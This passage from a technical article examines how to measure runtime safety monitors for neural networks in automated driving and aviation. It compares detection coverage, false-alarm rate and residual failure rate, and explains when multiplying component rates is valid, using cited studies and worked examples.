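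Different teams or suppliers often build the two parts, and neither can guarantee the residual rate alone. For System A, the company that combines the parts could require a network failure rate of at most 1% and a monitor that catches at least 90% of those failures. For System B, the requirements could be 0.2% and 50%. System A's monitor has to catch most of the network's failures, so it deserves closer scrutiny than System B's.

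The rates also show how much harm losing the monitor would do. Suppose a silent fault disables it for 10% of demands. Undetected failures then rise from 100 to 190 in System A, but only from 100 to 110 in System B. Regular checks that the monitor still works would therefore help System A much more.

The false-alarm rate shows how much the monitor reduces availability. If System A's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system's residual rate would not change, but a car that meets ten pedestrians an hour would stop unnecessarily about once an hour instead of once every five hours. How much this matters depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely. An aircraft in flight cannot, but Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024) that railway control systems already treat a long silence from a component as a malfunction and move to a safe state, so they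 can handle rejected outputs in the same way.

Reporting the rates separately makes it easier to reassess a system after a change. If the developer replaces only the monitor, the network's measured failure rate still holds, because the monitor does not change the network's answers. If the developer retrains the network, the developer must measure both rates again. Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's results are valid only for the network and operational design domain used in the test.

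### The case for a single figure

The strongest argument for reporting a single figure is that only the failure rate of the whole system measures harm. A pedestrian is in danger when the network fails and the monitor misses the failure, regardless of which part the developer finds easier to improve.

Weiss and Tonella (2021) argue in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that it makes no sense to judge the network on inputs the monitor flags, because the system does not use those outputs. They care whether the accepted outputs are accurate and whether the monitor rejects few inputs. Tests of the network alone and the monitor alone do not measure this.

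Reporting separate rates can also create bad incentives. A supplier paid for high detection coverage, for example, has a reason not to fix network errors that the monitor already catches. And if the rates come from different tests, they may not determine the system's failure rate.

The residual rate is also no harder to measure than coverage. By the zero-failure bound, System A needs about as many demands to support a residual rate of 0.1% as to support a coverage of 90%.

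These are good reasons to measure the residual rate directly and report it prominently, but not to leave out the other rates. The residual rate does not show the risk to the pedestrian that the monitor breaks down, or the risk to passengers of unnecessary emergency stops.

### Dividing accuracy and error

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues extended the earlier work in a 2025 paper that is also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. Their term describes a classifier combined with a mechanism that can reject its answers. They start from the classifier's accuracy α and its error rate ε, and divide each into an accepted part and a rejected part:

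| | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | α_w | ε_w | 1 − φ |
| Rejected | φ_c | φ_m | φ |
| Total | α | ε | 1 |

For System A, α is 99% and ε is 1%. The accepted parts are α_w = 97.02% and ε_w = 0.1%, and the rejected parts are φ_c = 1.98% and φ_m = 0.9%. Two ratios summarise the monitor:

- The "ε drop" is φ_m / ε, which is the same as detection coverage. It is 90% for System A and 50% for System B.
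- The "φ_m ratio" is φ_m / φ, the share of rejections that were justified. It is 31% for System A and only 5% for System B, whose better network gives the monitor fewer errors to find.

The paper describes nine ways to build such a system and tests seven. The percentages for the input and output processors in the table below are shares of all images, averaged over three image datasets with the same neural network as the classifier.

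| Architecture | How it works | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier calculates its own trust score | Not tested |
| Watchdog timer | Rejects answers that take unusually little or much time | Not tested |
| Input processor | Checks the input before classification | Rejected 3.2%, accepted 18.1% wrong answers |
| Output processor | Rejects answers with a confidence below 80% | Rejected 32.7%, accepted 5.1% wrong answers |
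| Safety wrapper | Combines checks on the input and output | Caught almost 90% of errors on one image dataset |
| Recovery blocks | Tries several classifiers in turn until one is confident | Few rejections but many errors on images when the last classifier rarely rejects |
| Voting | Accepts an answer if enough classifiers agree | Fewest undetected errors overall |
| Weighted voting | Gives more reliable classifiers more influence | Caught many errors but rejected many correct answers |
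| Stacking | Trains another classifier to combine the others' answers | Improved accuracy on two-class tasks, did poorly on images |

In their 2024 paper, Zoppi and colleagues wrote that a fail-controlled classifier can never be more accurate than the original. Stacking is an exception because the extra classifier can correct an answer as well as reject it.

The same monitor can have very different coverage with different classifiers. In tests on computer-network attacks, one monitor that checks inputs rejected 22.2% of the data whichever classifier it protected. It caught 79% of the errors of a random forest (a large set of decision trees), but only 6% of the errors of a simpler statistical classifier. A developer who replaced the random forest with the simpler classifier and kept the old coverage figure would greatly overestimate the share of errors the monitor catches.

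The best result came from data on faults in a metro system, where the same check caught 99.8% of the random forest's errors and rejected almost no correct answers. Khokhar and colleagues had deliberately left one kind of fault out of the training data, and that fault appeared in about 12% of the test data. The random forest was wrong on 12.6% of the test data, so nearly all its errors probably came from that one kind of fault, which the check happened to detect.

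Separate figures also make it easier to spot inconsistencies. The image input processor in the table rejected only 3.2% of all images. According to another table in the paper, it rejected 83% to 99% of "unknown" images, which the researchers altered or generated to be unlike the training data. Unknown images made up a fifth of each test set, so the overall rejection rate should have been about 18% or more.

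### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The three measures of Guerin and colleagues can also account for some errors being more harmful than others. An evaluator gives each situation a safety score. Let S be the average score with the network alone, S_m the average with the monitor added, and S* the average with a perfect network. Then:

Safety Gain = S_m − S

Residual Hazard = S* − S_m

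When these are added, S_m cancels out:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = S* − S

The sum is the hazard of the network without a monitor, so it must be the same for every monitor tested with that network on the same data. Availability Cost is calculated similarly, as the "mission" score without the monitor minus the score with it. The mission score measures how well the system does its job.

In the simplest scoring, an undetected failure gets a safety score of 0 and everything else gets 1. The measures are then shares of all demands. System A has a Safety Gain of 0.9%, a Residual Hazard of 0.1% and an Availability Cost of 1.98%. Readers can convert them into the usual rates:

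Detection coverage = Safety Gain / (Safety Gain + Residual Hazard)

False-alarm rate = Availability Cost / (1 − Safety Gain − Residual Hazard)

A more detailed scoring could treat reading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit as worse than reading a 30 km/h limit as 20. It could also count the harm done by false alarms. Guerin and colleagues used this kind of scoring for the drone that has to find an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone would finally choose, partly because the monitor sometimes rejected good sites.

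### What a combined score loses

Weiss and Tonella propose a single score for the network and monitor together. Their S₁ score is the harmonic mean of a, the accuracy on accepted inputs, and Δ, the acceptance rate:

S₁ = 2 / (1/a + 1/Δ)

A harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so a monitor that rejects almost everything scores close to zero. This is a sensible result for a system like System C.

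Systems with very different error rates can get the same S₁, a score that combines the share of inputs the monitor accepts with the network's accuracy on them. Weiss and Tonella tested monitors that reject an image when the network's confidence is too low. On a set of everyday objects, the monitor accepted 80% of images and the network was right on 90% of those. On European traffic signs, the monitor accepted 75% and the network was right on 97%. Both pairs have an S₁ of 0.85, although accepted answers were wrong 10% of the time for everyday objects and 3% for traffic signs.

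A more dangerous setting can also get a higher score. With a looser threshold on the everyday objects, the monitor accepted 97% of images and S₁ rose to 0.90, but 17% of the accepted answers were wrong.

System A is an even clearer example. Turning its monitor off lowers a from 99.9% to 99% and raises Δ from 97.1% to 100%. S₁ rises from 0.985 to 0.995, even though undetected failures increase tenfold.

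A weighted version of the score, S_β, gives accuracy more weight when β is smaller. System A scores higher with its monitor on if β is below about 0.55. The result therefore depends on the choice of β, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot check how that choice affected it. Weiss and Tonella say that accuracy on accepted inputs should always be considered together with the acceptance rate, and they publish both alongside S₁.

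### Three monitors on a runway detector

The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows what separate figures can reveal about real monitors. They began with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and kept the 64% that were within the limits of the approach cone. They split these by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to count as new data. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

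The network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The 2,212 test images showed 79 further runways. The network's box counted as a close match to the true runway only if their overlap was at least 70% of the area they covered together. Any extra box also made the answer wrong.

The three monitors described earlier worked in sequence. If the approach-cone and image-statistics monitors both accepted an image, the network looked for the runway, and the internal-values monitor then checked the network's output. The approach cone extended three nautical miles from the runway and four degrees to either side of the correct path.

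In the table below, the first three measures are shares of all images, and the last two columns convert them into the usual rates.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Detection coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
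| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Cone and statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Cone and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| Statistics and internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the network's errors at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. This trade-off looks less favorable when compared with chance. A monitor that flagged 20% of images at random would flag about 20% of the errors and about 20% of the correct answers. The approach-cone and image-statistics monitors did barely better than this on ordinary test images. Only the internal-values monitor was clearly better than chance.

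The accepted answers were also only slightly more reliable than before, with an error rate of 17.7% instead of 20.2%.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined Safety Gain (9.7%) nearly matches the sum of their individual gains (12.7%). This shows that the monitors mostly catch different errors, but not that each specialises in a particular kind. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, together they would catch about 51%, close to the measured 48%.

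The approach-cone and image-statistics monitors are designed to catch problems other than the network's errors on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues therefore also tested the image-statistics monitor on corrupted images. In moderate fog it caught 76% of the errors but also flagged 79% of the correct answers, so it was no better than chance there either. They consider frequent rejections acceptable in such conditions because the conditions are rare.

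Availability Cost can be misleadingly low when the network performs poorly. In the tests with heavy noise, the image-statistics monitor rejected every image, yet its Availability Cost was only 18.4%, lower than the 31.1% for all three monitors on ordinary images. Availability Cost is a share of all images, and the network got so few noisy images right that the monitor had few correct outputs to reject. The false-alarm rate, which was 100%, shows the problem clearly.

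### A monitor with few false alarms

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used the same three measures in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their "fuzzy" monitor learns human-readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image brightness to an object detector's errors. They tested it on roughly 2,300 images from ordinary driving, after excluding two groups of conditions in which the detector had been unreliable.

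One test counted every missed object as an error, while another counted only hazardous errors, meaning missed objects directly ahead of the car. For comparison, the researchers tested other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random and one that used a neural network.

| Test and monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missed objects, fuzzy monitor | 1.75% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 4% |
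| Hazardous errors, fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Hazardous errors, random monitor | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% | 40% |
| Hazardous errors, neural-network monitor | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% | 85% |

The fuzzy monitor caught only 4% of the detector's errors, while the three runway monitors together caught 48% of theirs. Yet the fuzzy monitor looks far better when judged by Availability Cost alone, at 1.4% compared with 31.1%, because it rarely raises an alarm and so rarely interrupts the car.

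The monitor caught none of the hazardous errors. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability. The results support only the claim about availability. The researchers suggest that there was little safety left to gain after they had excluded the difficult conditions, but the detector still made a hazardous error in about 0.5% of the images, or about 11 images. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hazardous errors the monitor catches runs from 0% to about 28%.

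In the test that counted all missed objects, Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should have added up to the same total for all five monitors, since the detector and images were supposedly the same. The totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%. Either some of the figures are wrong or the monitors were not tested on the same errors, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

### A minimal report

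A useful report gives the main rates, their confidence intervals, and enough detail about the test to interpret them. The table below does this for System A and for the runway detector with all three monitors. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of demands or images.

| Item | System A (invented) | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Network failure rate | 1.00% (0.94% to 1.06%) | 20.2% (18.5% to 21.9%) |
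| Detection coverage | 90% (88% to 92%) | 48% (43% to 53%) |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% (1.9% to 2.1%) | 39% (37% to 41%) |
| Residual failure rate | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%) | 10.5% (9.2% to 11.8%) |
| Sample size | 100,000 encounters, including 1,000 network failures | 2,212 images of 79 runways, including about 447 network failures |
| Operational profile | 90% day and 10% night, sampled from driving records | Synthetic images, not weighted by how often real landings produce them |
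| Versions | Network 4.2, monitor 1.7, alarm threshold 0.35 | Small YOLOv5 with a confidence threshold of 0.695, and three monitors with public code |

System B's report would show the same residual failure rate and interval as System A's, but its network failure rate would be 0.20% (0.17% to 0.23%) and its detection coverage 50% (43% to 57%). The coverage interval is wider because it is based on only 200 network failures.

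The runway intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every image were independent, but the test has an average of 28 images per runway. The runway rates are also per image, so they cannot be compared directly with System A's rates, which are per encounter. A report therefore has to state what it counts as one demand.

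## Can the two rates be multiplied?

Multiplying the network failure rate by the missed-failure rate gives the residual failure rate if the missed-failure rate describes the same network's failures under the same operational profile. In the invented System A, the network fails on 1% of demands and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, so undetected failures occur on 0.1% of demands. The product can be badly wrong if the two rates come from different versions of the network, different conditions or the wrong kind of average. Even when the product is correct, multiplying rarely reduces the testing needed unless the developer can produce realistic failures artificially.

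### Why developers want to multiply

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call multiplying the two rates an "illusory" solution, because the monitor's detection coverage depends on the network. The argument for multiplying is that a monitor is ideally much simpler than the network, so engineers can test it extensively in simulation and become confident in its coverage. They then multiply one minus the coverage by the rate at which the network causes hazards to estimate the accident rate of the whole car. Neither rate is extremely small, so measuring each should take far less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. Developers who retrain the network often would also be able to keep the old coverage figure and measure only the new network.

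Developers of self-driving cars have used a similar argument for cars with several sensing systems. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), checking a car's sensing directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. The paper proposes building several subsystems separately, each with a different technology, and assuming that their mistakes are approximately independent. Much smaller data sets would then be enough.

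Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much the independence assumption reduces the test data needed. Suppose a car may have at most one fatal perception failure in five billion kilometres. If it has two networks that fail independently, and an accident happens only when both fail, each network can fail as often as once in about 70,000 kilometres. The amount of test data needed falls by a factor of almost 29,000.

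Gottschalk and colleagues then tested the assumption on simple image-recognition tasks. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting weights had errors with a correlation of about 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. If each network is wrong on 1% of images, a correlation of 0.60 means both are wrong on about 0.6% of them. Independent networks would both be wrong on only 0.01%. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to achieve the hoped-for saving.

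These networks all performed the same task, whereas a monitor only has to check whether the network's answer is right. But a monitor that is also a neural network, trained on similar images, could easily fail on some of the same inputs as the first network.

### When the product is exact

The multiplication does not require independence if the developer uses the right missed-failure rate:

P(network fails and monitor misses it) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it | network fails)

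The vertical bar means "given that". The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however strongly the two parts tend to fail together. For System A, 1,000/100,000 × 100/1,000 gives 100 undetected failures in 100,000 demands.

They cancel only because they are counts of the same 1,000 failures. Both rates must therefore refer to the same version of the network, the same monitor and alarm threshold, the same operational profile, and the same definitions of a failure and a demand. A network failure rate per encounter, for example, cannot be multiplied by a missed-failure rate per frame.

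The rule extends to several checks in a row. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) applies it to a system that checks a draft answer first with a fixed set of rules and then with a second AI model. The probability that a draft is wrong and passes both checks is the product of three factors: how often drafts are wrong, how often the rules pass a wrong draft, and how often the second model accepts a wrong draft that the rules have passed. If System A had a second monitor, the developer would have to test it on the 100 failures that the first one missed, because a monitor that catches 90% of all the network's failures might catch none of those 100.

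*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI models that write and check software, distinguishes two miss rates that developers could easily confuse. The first is the checker's miss rate on the builder's flawed outputs, which can be multiplied by the rate of flawed outputs to give the rate at which flaws escape. The second is the checker's miss rate on flaws that testers planted independently of the builder. The difference between the two shows whether the checker has particular trouble with this builder's mistakes. The paper recommends measuring this difference separately for each class of flaw, because a checker might be independent of the builder on memory errors but not on access control.

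### How averages hide the hard demands

The network in the earlier example misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night, and 90% of the car's encounters happen by day. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of the network's failures by day but 70% at night.

| | Share of demands | Network failure rate | Detection coverage | Undetected failures, as a share of all demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.9 × 0.5% × 2% = 0.009% |
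| Night | 10% | 5.5% | 70% | 0.1 × 5.5% × 30% = 0.165% |

The average network failure rate is 1%. The average coverage, calculated in the same way, is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. Multiplying 1% by the remaining 4.8% gives a residual failure rate of 0.048%. The true rate is the sum of the last column, 0.174%, which is 3.6 times as high.

Every measurement in this example is correct. The mistake is to weight the coverage by demands instead of by the network's failures, 55% of which happen at night. Weighted by failures, the coverage is 82.6%, and 1% × 17.4% gives the correct 0.174%.

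Popov and Strigini derived a general formula for this error. Let θ be the network's failure rate on one kind of demand and c the monitor's coverage on that kind. E[ ] stands for the average over all demands, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The residual failure rate is then:

E[θ × (1 − c)] = E[θ] − E[θ × c]

The covariance of θ and c measures whether they tend to be high on the same demands. Its definition is:

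Cov(θ, c) = E[θ × c] − E[θ] × E[c]

Using this to replace E[θ × c] in the first equation gives:

Residual failure rate = E[θ] × (1 − E[c]) − Cov(θ, c)

The first term is the product of the averages, and the developer left out the covariance. In the example, E[θ × c] is 0.826% and E[θ] × E[c] is 0.952%, so the covariance is −0.126%. Subtracting it raises the total from 0.048% to 0.174%.

The product can also be too high. If the monitor used a thermal camera that caught 70% of failures by day and 98% at night, the product of the averages would be 0.272%, but the true rate would be only 0.146%. Popov and Strigini point out that the product is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, however, the product is more likely to be too low, because darkness, rain and glare make both more likely to fail.

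Popov and Strigini define θ as the chance that a program fails on a given demand if it is picked at random from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. For a neural network, these would include networks trained from different random starting weights. A coverage figure averaged over all of them might not apply to the one in the car.

Bensalem and colleagues make a similar distinction for proofs about whole systems. They consider a single failure rate sufficient for the perception network if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures may be related, they recommend assessing the network's reliability separately for each input.

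### A safer network that made the car less safe

Terrosi and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether retraining a neural network can make its monitor less effective. The network drove a car through a simulated city, handling everything from perception to movement. The monitor used no machine learning, and it used lidar, which the network did not. It tracked nearby objects, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and triggered the emergency brake if the car was about to get too close to stop.

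The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. They combined 150 starting points, each with a random route through 15 other places, with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other levels had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or both.

Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the hazard by luck, which would have counted as the monitor's success. Coverage here means the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so alarms that came too late counted as misses.

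The results with twice as many vehicles were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the network's own crash rate fell by 26%, but the crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. The same thing happened at the other three traffic levels, where the crash rate with the monitor rose by between 4% and 14%.

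The last column is the crash rate without the monitor multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent. At the fifth stage, 0.51 × 40% is 0.20. Multiplication works here because both figures come from the same network. A developer who reused the second stage's coverage of 75% would instead calculate 0.51 × 25%, or 0.13. Averaged over all four traffic levels, this shortcut gives 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the correct figure of 0.174.

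Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, so the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor. This alone would lower coverage without making the car less safe. For the car to become less safe, retraining must also introduce new failures that the monitor misses. Suppose System A's developer removes 500 failures that the monitor caught and introduces 50 that it misses. The network now fails 550 times instead of 1,000, but undetected failures rise from 100 to 150. Using the old missed-failure rate of 10%, the developer would expect only 55 undetected failures.

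In the simulation, the monitor's coverage changed when the network changed, even though the monitor used a different sensor and method from the network. Coverage can therefore depend on the network even when the monitor is designed independently of it.

The experiment has limits, most of which Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge. The car was so immature that even the best network crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres, and a mature network might change in different ways. The monitor could not cause accidents, although sudden braking on a real road can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues offer their results as proof that the effect exists and do not estimate how common it is.

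Each network had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, so the rise from 0.17 to 0.20 crashes per kilometre could also be due to chance. The fall in coverage from 75% to 60% is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The rise in the crash rate is more convincing because it occurred at all four traffic levels, though these tests shared the same routes and the same two networks.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the network and monitor together whenever the network changes. This takes much more work than testing the new network alone, but their results give no reason to expect the old coverage to remain valid.

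### Monitors that improved with the network

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of image classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using three training methods for each. They tested two monitors on each network after every tenth pass through the training data. As the networks became more accurate, the monitors became better at detecting unfamiliar images. For one kind of classifier, the best versions from the three training methods had accuracies of 89.8%, 93.1% and 94.6%. The simpler monitor's AUROC (a score for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones) was 0.82, 0.85 and 0.87 respectively.

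Terrosi and colleagues measured how many of the network's crashes the monitor prevented, and those crashes changed as the network learned. Henriksson and colleagues instead measured how well the monitors recognised a fixed set of unfamiliar images, whether or not the network got them wrong. A monitor's AUROC can therefore rise as the network learns, even while the monitor catches a smaller share of the network's errors.

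The monitors also worked differently. The lidar monitor stayed the same throughout and had no access to the network. Henriksson and colleagues used two monitors that both relied on the classifier's own output values, so a better classifier gave them better information. They also refitted the monitors to each saved version of the classifier, whereas Terrosi and colleagues deliberately left theirs unchanged.

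Even in Henriksson and colleagues' tests, the improvement had limits. The monitors missed more unfamiliar images with the most accurate networks. These networks had begun to overfit, learning details of the training images that do not help with new ones. The researchers attribute the additional misses partly to overconfidence and partly to an overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar sets.

The extended version, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, added two more networks, a third monitor and two more sets of unfamiliar images. The clear link between accuracy and AUROC appeared only for the original set. It was weaker for photographs of house numbers and absent for random noise. Networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point could differ in AUROC by as much as 10% on the original set and 20% on house numbers. A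 developer therefore cannot assume that a monitor will work equally well with a new version of the network just because the two versions are equally accurate.

### Does multiplying save any testing?

Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 demands and its monitor catches 99% of those failures. The residual failure rate is then one in a million demands, and demonstrating it directly with 95% confidence takes about 3 million demands without an undetected failure.

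Testing the parts separately seems to take about 30,300 tests, a hundredth as many as the direct test. It takes about 30,000 demands to show that the network fails at most once in 10,000, and 299 network failures, all caught, to show that the monitor's coverage is at least 99%.

But the network fails only once in 10,000 demands, so collecting 299 failures takes about 3 million demands, which eliminates the saving.

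This happens with any pair of rates. If the network failure rate is p and the coverage is c, the developer needs about 3/(1 − c) network failures, and each takes an average of 1/p demands to appear. The total is about 3/(p × (1 − c)) demands. Since p × (1 − c) is the residual failure rate, the direct test needs the same number.

Separate tests can even take slightly longer. Each has a 5% chance of passing a part that is not good enough, so the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be nearly 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer could allow 2.5% for each test. The monitor would then have to catch 368 failures in a row, which takes about 3.7 million demands. Gottschalk and colleagues make the same kind of correction when they calculate how much test data redundant networks need.

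Assuming that two networks fail independently saves testing because it replaces evidence about how often they fail together. But checking the assumption for very rare failures would require enough data to observe joint failures, which is the testing the developer wanted to avoid. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for reducing the test driving that driver-assistance and automated driving systems need. It found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace test driving.

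Developers who change only the monitor can avoid some new testing. If they kept the sensor recordings from 299 network failures, they can replay them through the new monitor in minutes. The recordings are a fair test only if nobody used them to design the new monitor or set its threshold. Replaying them cannot show what would have happened after an alarm unless a simulator can calculate how the car would have moved.

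### Simulated and injected failures

The other way to reduce testing is to make the network fail more often. If it fails on one in ten demands in simulated heavy rain, the developer can collect 299 failures from about 3,000 demands instead of 3 million. Engineers can also use fault injection, deliberately introducing faults such as a blurred camera image, a partly covered lens or altered network weights to see how the rest of the system responds.

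The resulting coverage is useful only if the monitor catches artificial failures about as often as natural ones. Popov and Strigini describe a case where this is a reasonable assumption. Cosmic radiation occasionally changes a bit in a computer's memory, and engineers can make this happen more often by putting the computer in a much stronger beam. If the beam has the same mix of radiation and hits the same parts, it should cause the same kinds of faults that occur in normal use. The beam must also be weak enough that the system can deal with each fault before the next one arrives.

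Software design faults are different because nobody knows which faults remain in the program. A tester can insert common programming mistakes, but how well a monitor catches them may be unrelated to how well it catches the real faults. Popov and Strigini add that such tests may not rank products correctly, because the best product could do worst on the inserted faults.

A neural network can have both hardware faults and blind spots. Radiation can change its stored weights, and a beam test can show how many of the resulting failures the monitor catches. Blind spots are more like software design faults. If the network misses people in wheelchairs, testing it with radiation or blurred images won't necessarily produce similar failures. The coverage of the runway system's image-statistics monitor varied widely from one kind of blur to another, so the choice of fault can matter a lot.

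*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Its upper limit on the probability that a monitor misses a fault has three terms:

Target miss rate + 1 / (number of calibration examples + 1) + TV

The developer chooses the target and uses the calibration examples to set the alarm threshold. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in the calibration data differ from those in service. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two fault distributions.

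Suppose the target is 1% and there are 999 calibration examples. If the real faults follow the same distribution as the calibration faults, the limit is 1.1%. If 20% of the real faults are of a kind that never appeared in the calibration data, TV is at least 20% and the limit rises to at least 21.1%. Adding more calibration examples of the old kinds can reduce the limit by at most 0.1 percentage points. The developer cannot calculate TV without knowing which faults occur in service.

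A small number of natural failures can still provide a useful check on an estimate from fault injection. If the coverage estimated from fault injection is 99% but the monitor misses 3 of the first 20 natural failures, the developer should reject the estimate, because the chance of missing three or more would be only about 1 in 1,000 if the coverage were 99%. If the monitor catches all 20, the result is much less informative, because this would happen 36% of the time even with a coverage of only 95%. Popov and Strigini call for published comparisons between predictions from fault injection and results in real operation.

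### A monitor that may be perfect

The problems with coverage arise because it depends on the network's particular failures, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that do not depend on one network. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers a monitor that checks actions proposed by another program and switches to a fallback if necessary. It assumes that the safety argument for this arrangement fails with at most a small probability, η, for every program in a defined class. Retraining would not invalidate such a guarantee if the new network still belonged to the class. But η is an input to the mathematics, so the developer has to justify it separately.

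Littlewood and Rushby (2010) propose another solution in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They multiply the failure rate of one part by the probability that the other is imperfect, meaning it contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand.

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The evidence only had to show that it failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that its design contains no faults.

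Call the complex part A and the simple part B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's argument has two steps:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

A perfect B never fails, so both can fail only if B is imperfect. The first step is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The second step works because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails on a dark evening, the demand was probably hard, and B may be more likely to fail on it too. But once the two probabilities are known, A's failure gives no further evidence about whether B's design contains a fault.

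In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and a misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both estimates wrong at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults that affect both parts:

Probability of system failure ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 1,000 plausible for both p_A and p_B, and 1 in 100,000 for C. The limit is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of it comes from C, so improving either part would barely lower it.

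For a monitor that checks another component continuously, they derive a similar formula for the rate of undetected failures:

Undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F × P

F is the failure rate of the monitored component, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor. For the network that fails once in ten hours, a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect would give a limit of one undetected failure in 10,000 hours, plus M.

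The 1 in 1,000 is the assessor's probability that the monitor's design is imperfect, not the rate at which the monitor misses failures. Every car of that model would share the design. A perfect monitor would miss nothing in any car, but an imperfect one would have the same fault in all of them, and in the worst case it would catch no failures.

An advantage of this method is that after retraining the network, the developer would need to measure only the new version, which is not enough with ordinary coverage. Retraining changes F but not P, because a perfect monitor also catches the new network's failures.

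But the assessor needs strong evidence for P. Littlewood and Rushby suggest making the monitor a very simple program, with a computer-checked formal proof that it meets its specification. Their figure for P includes the chance of mistakes in writing the specification mathematically, gaps between the proof and the running program, and errors in the proof-checking software. They also require extensive testing. If the monitor fails even one of the final tests, it is certainly imperfect, and the developer has to replace it.

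This rules out most learned monitors. For example, the lidar-based monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues missed about a third of the network's failures at its fixed threshold, so its probability of being imperfect is 1. The formula then reduces to M + F, which gives the monitor no credit for the failures it does catch. Bensalem and colleagues' argument against claiming that a network is perfect applies equally to learned monitors.

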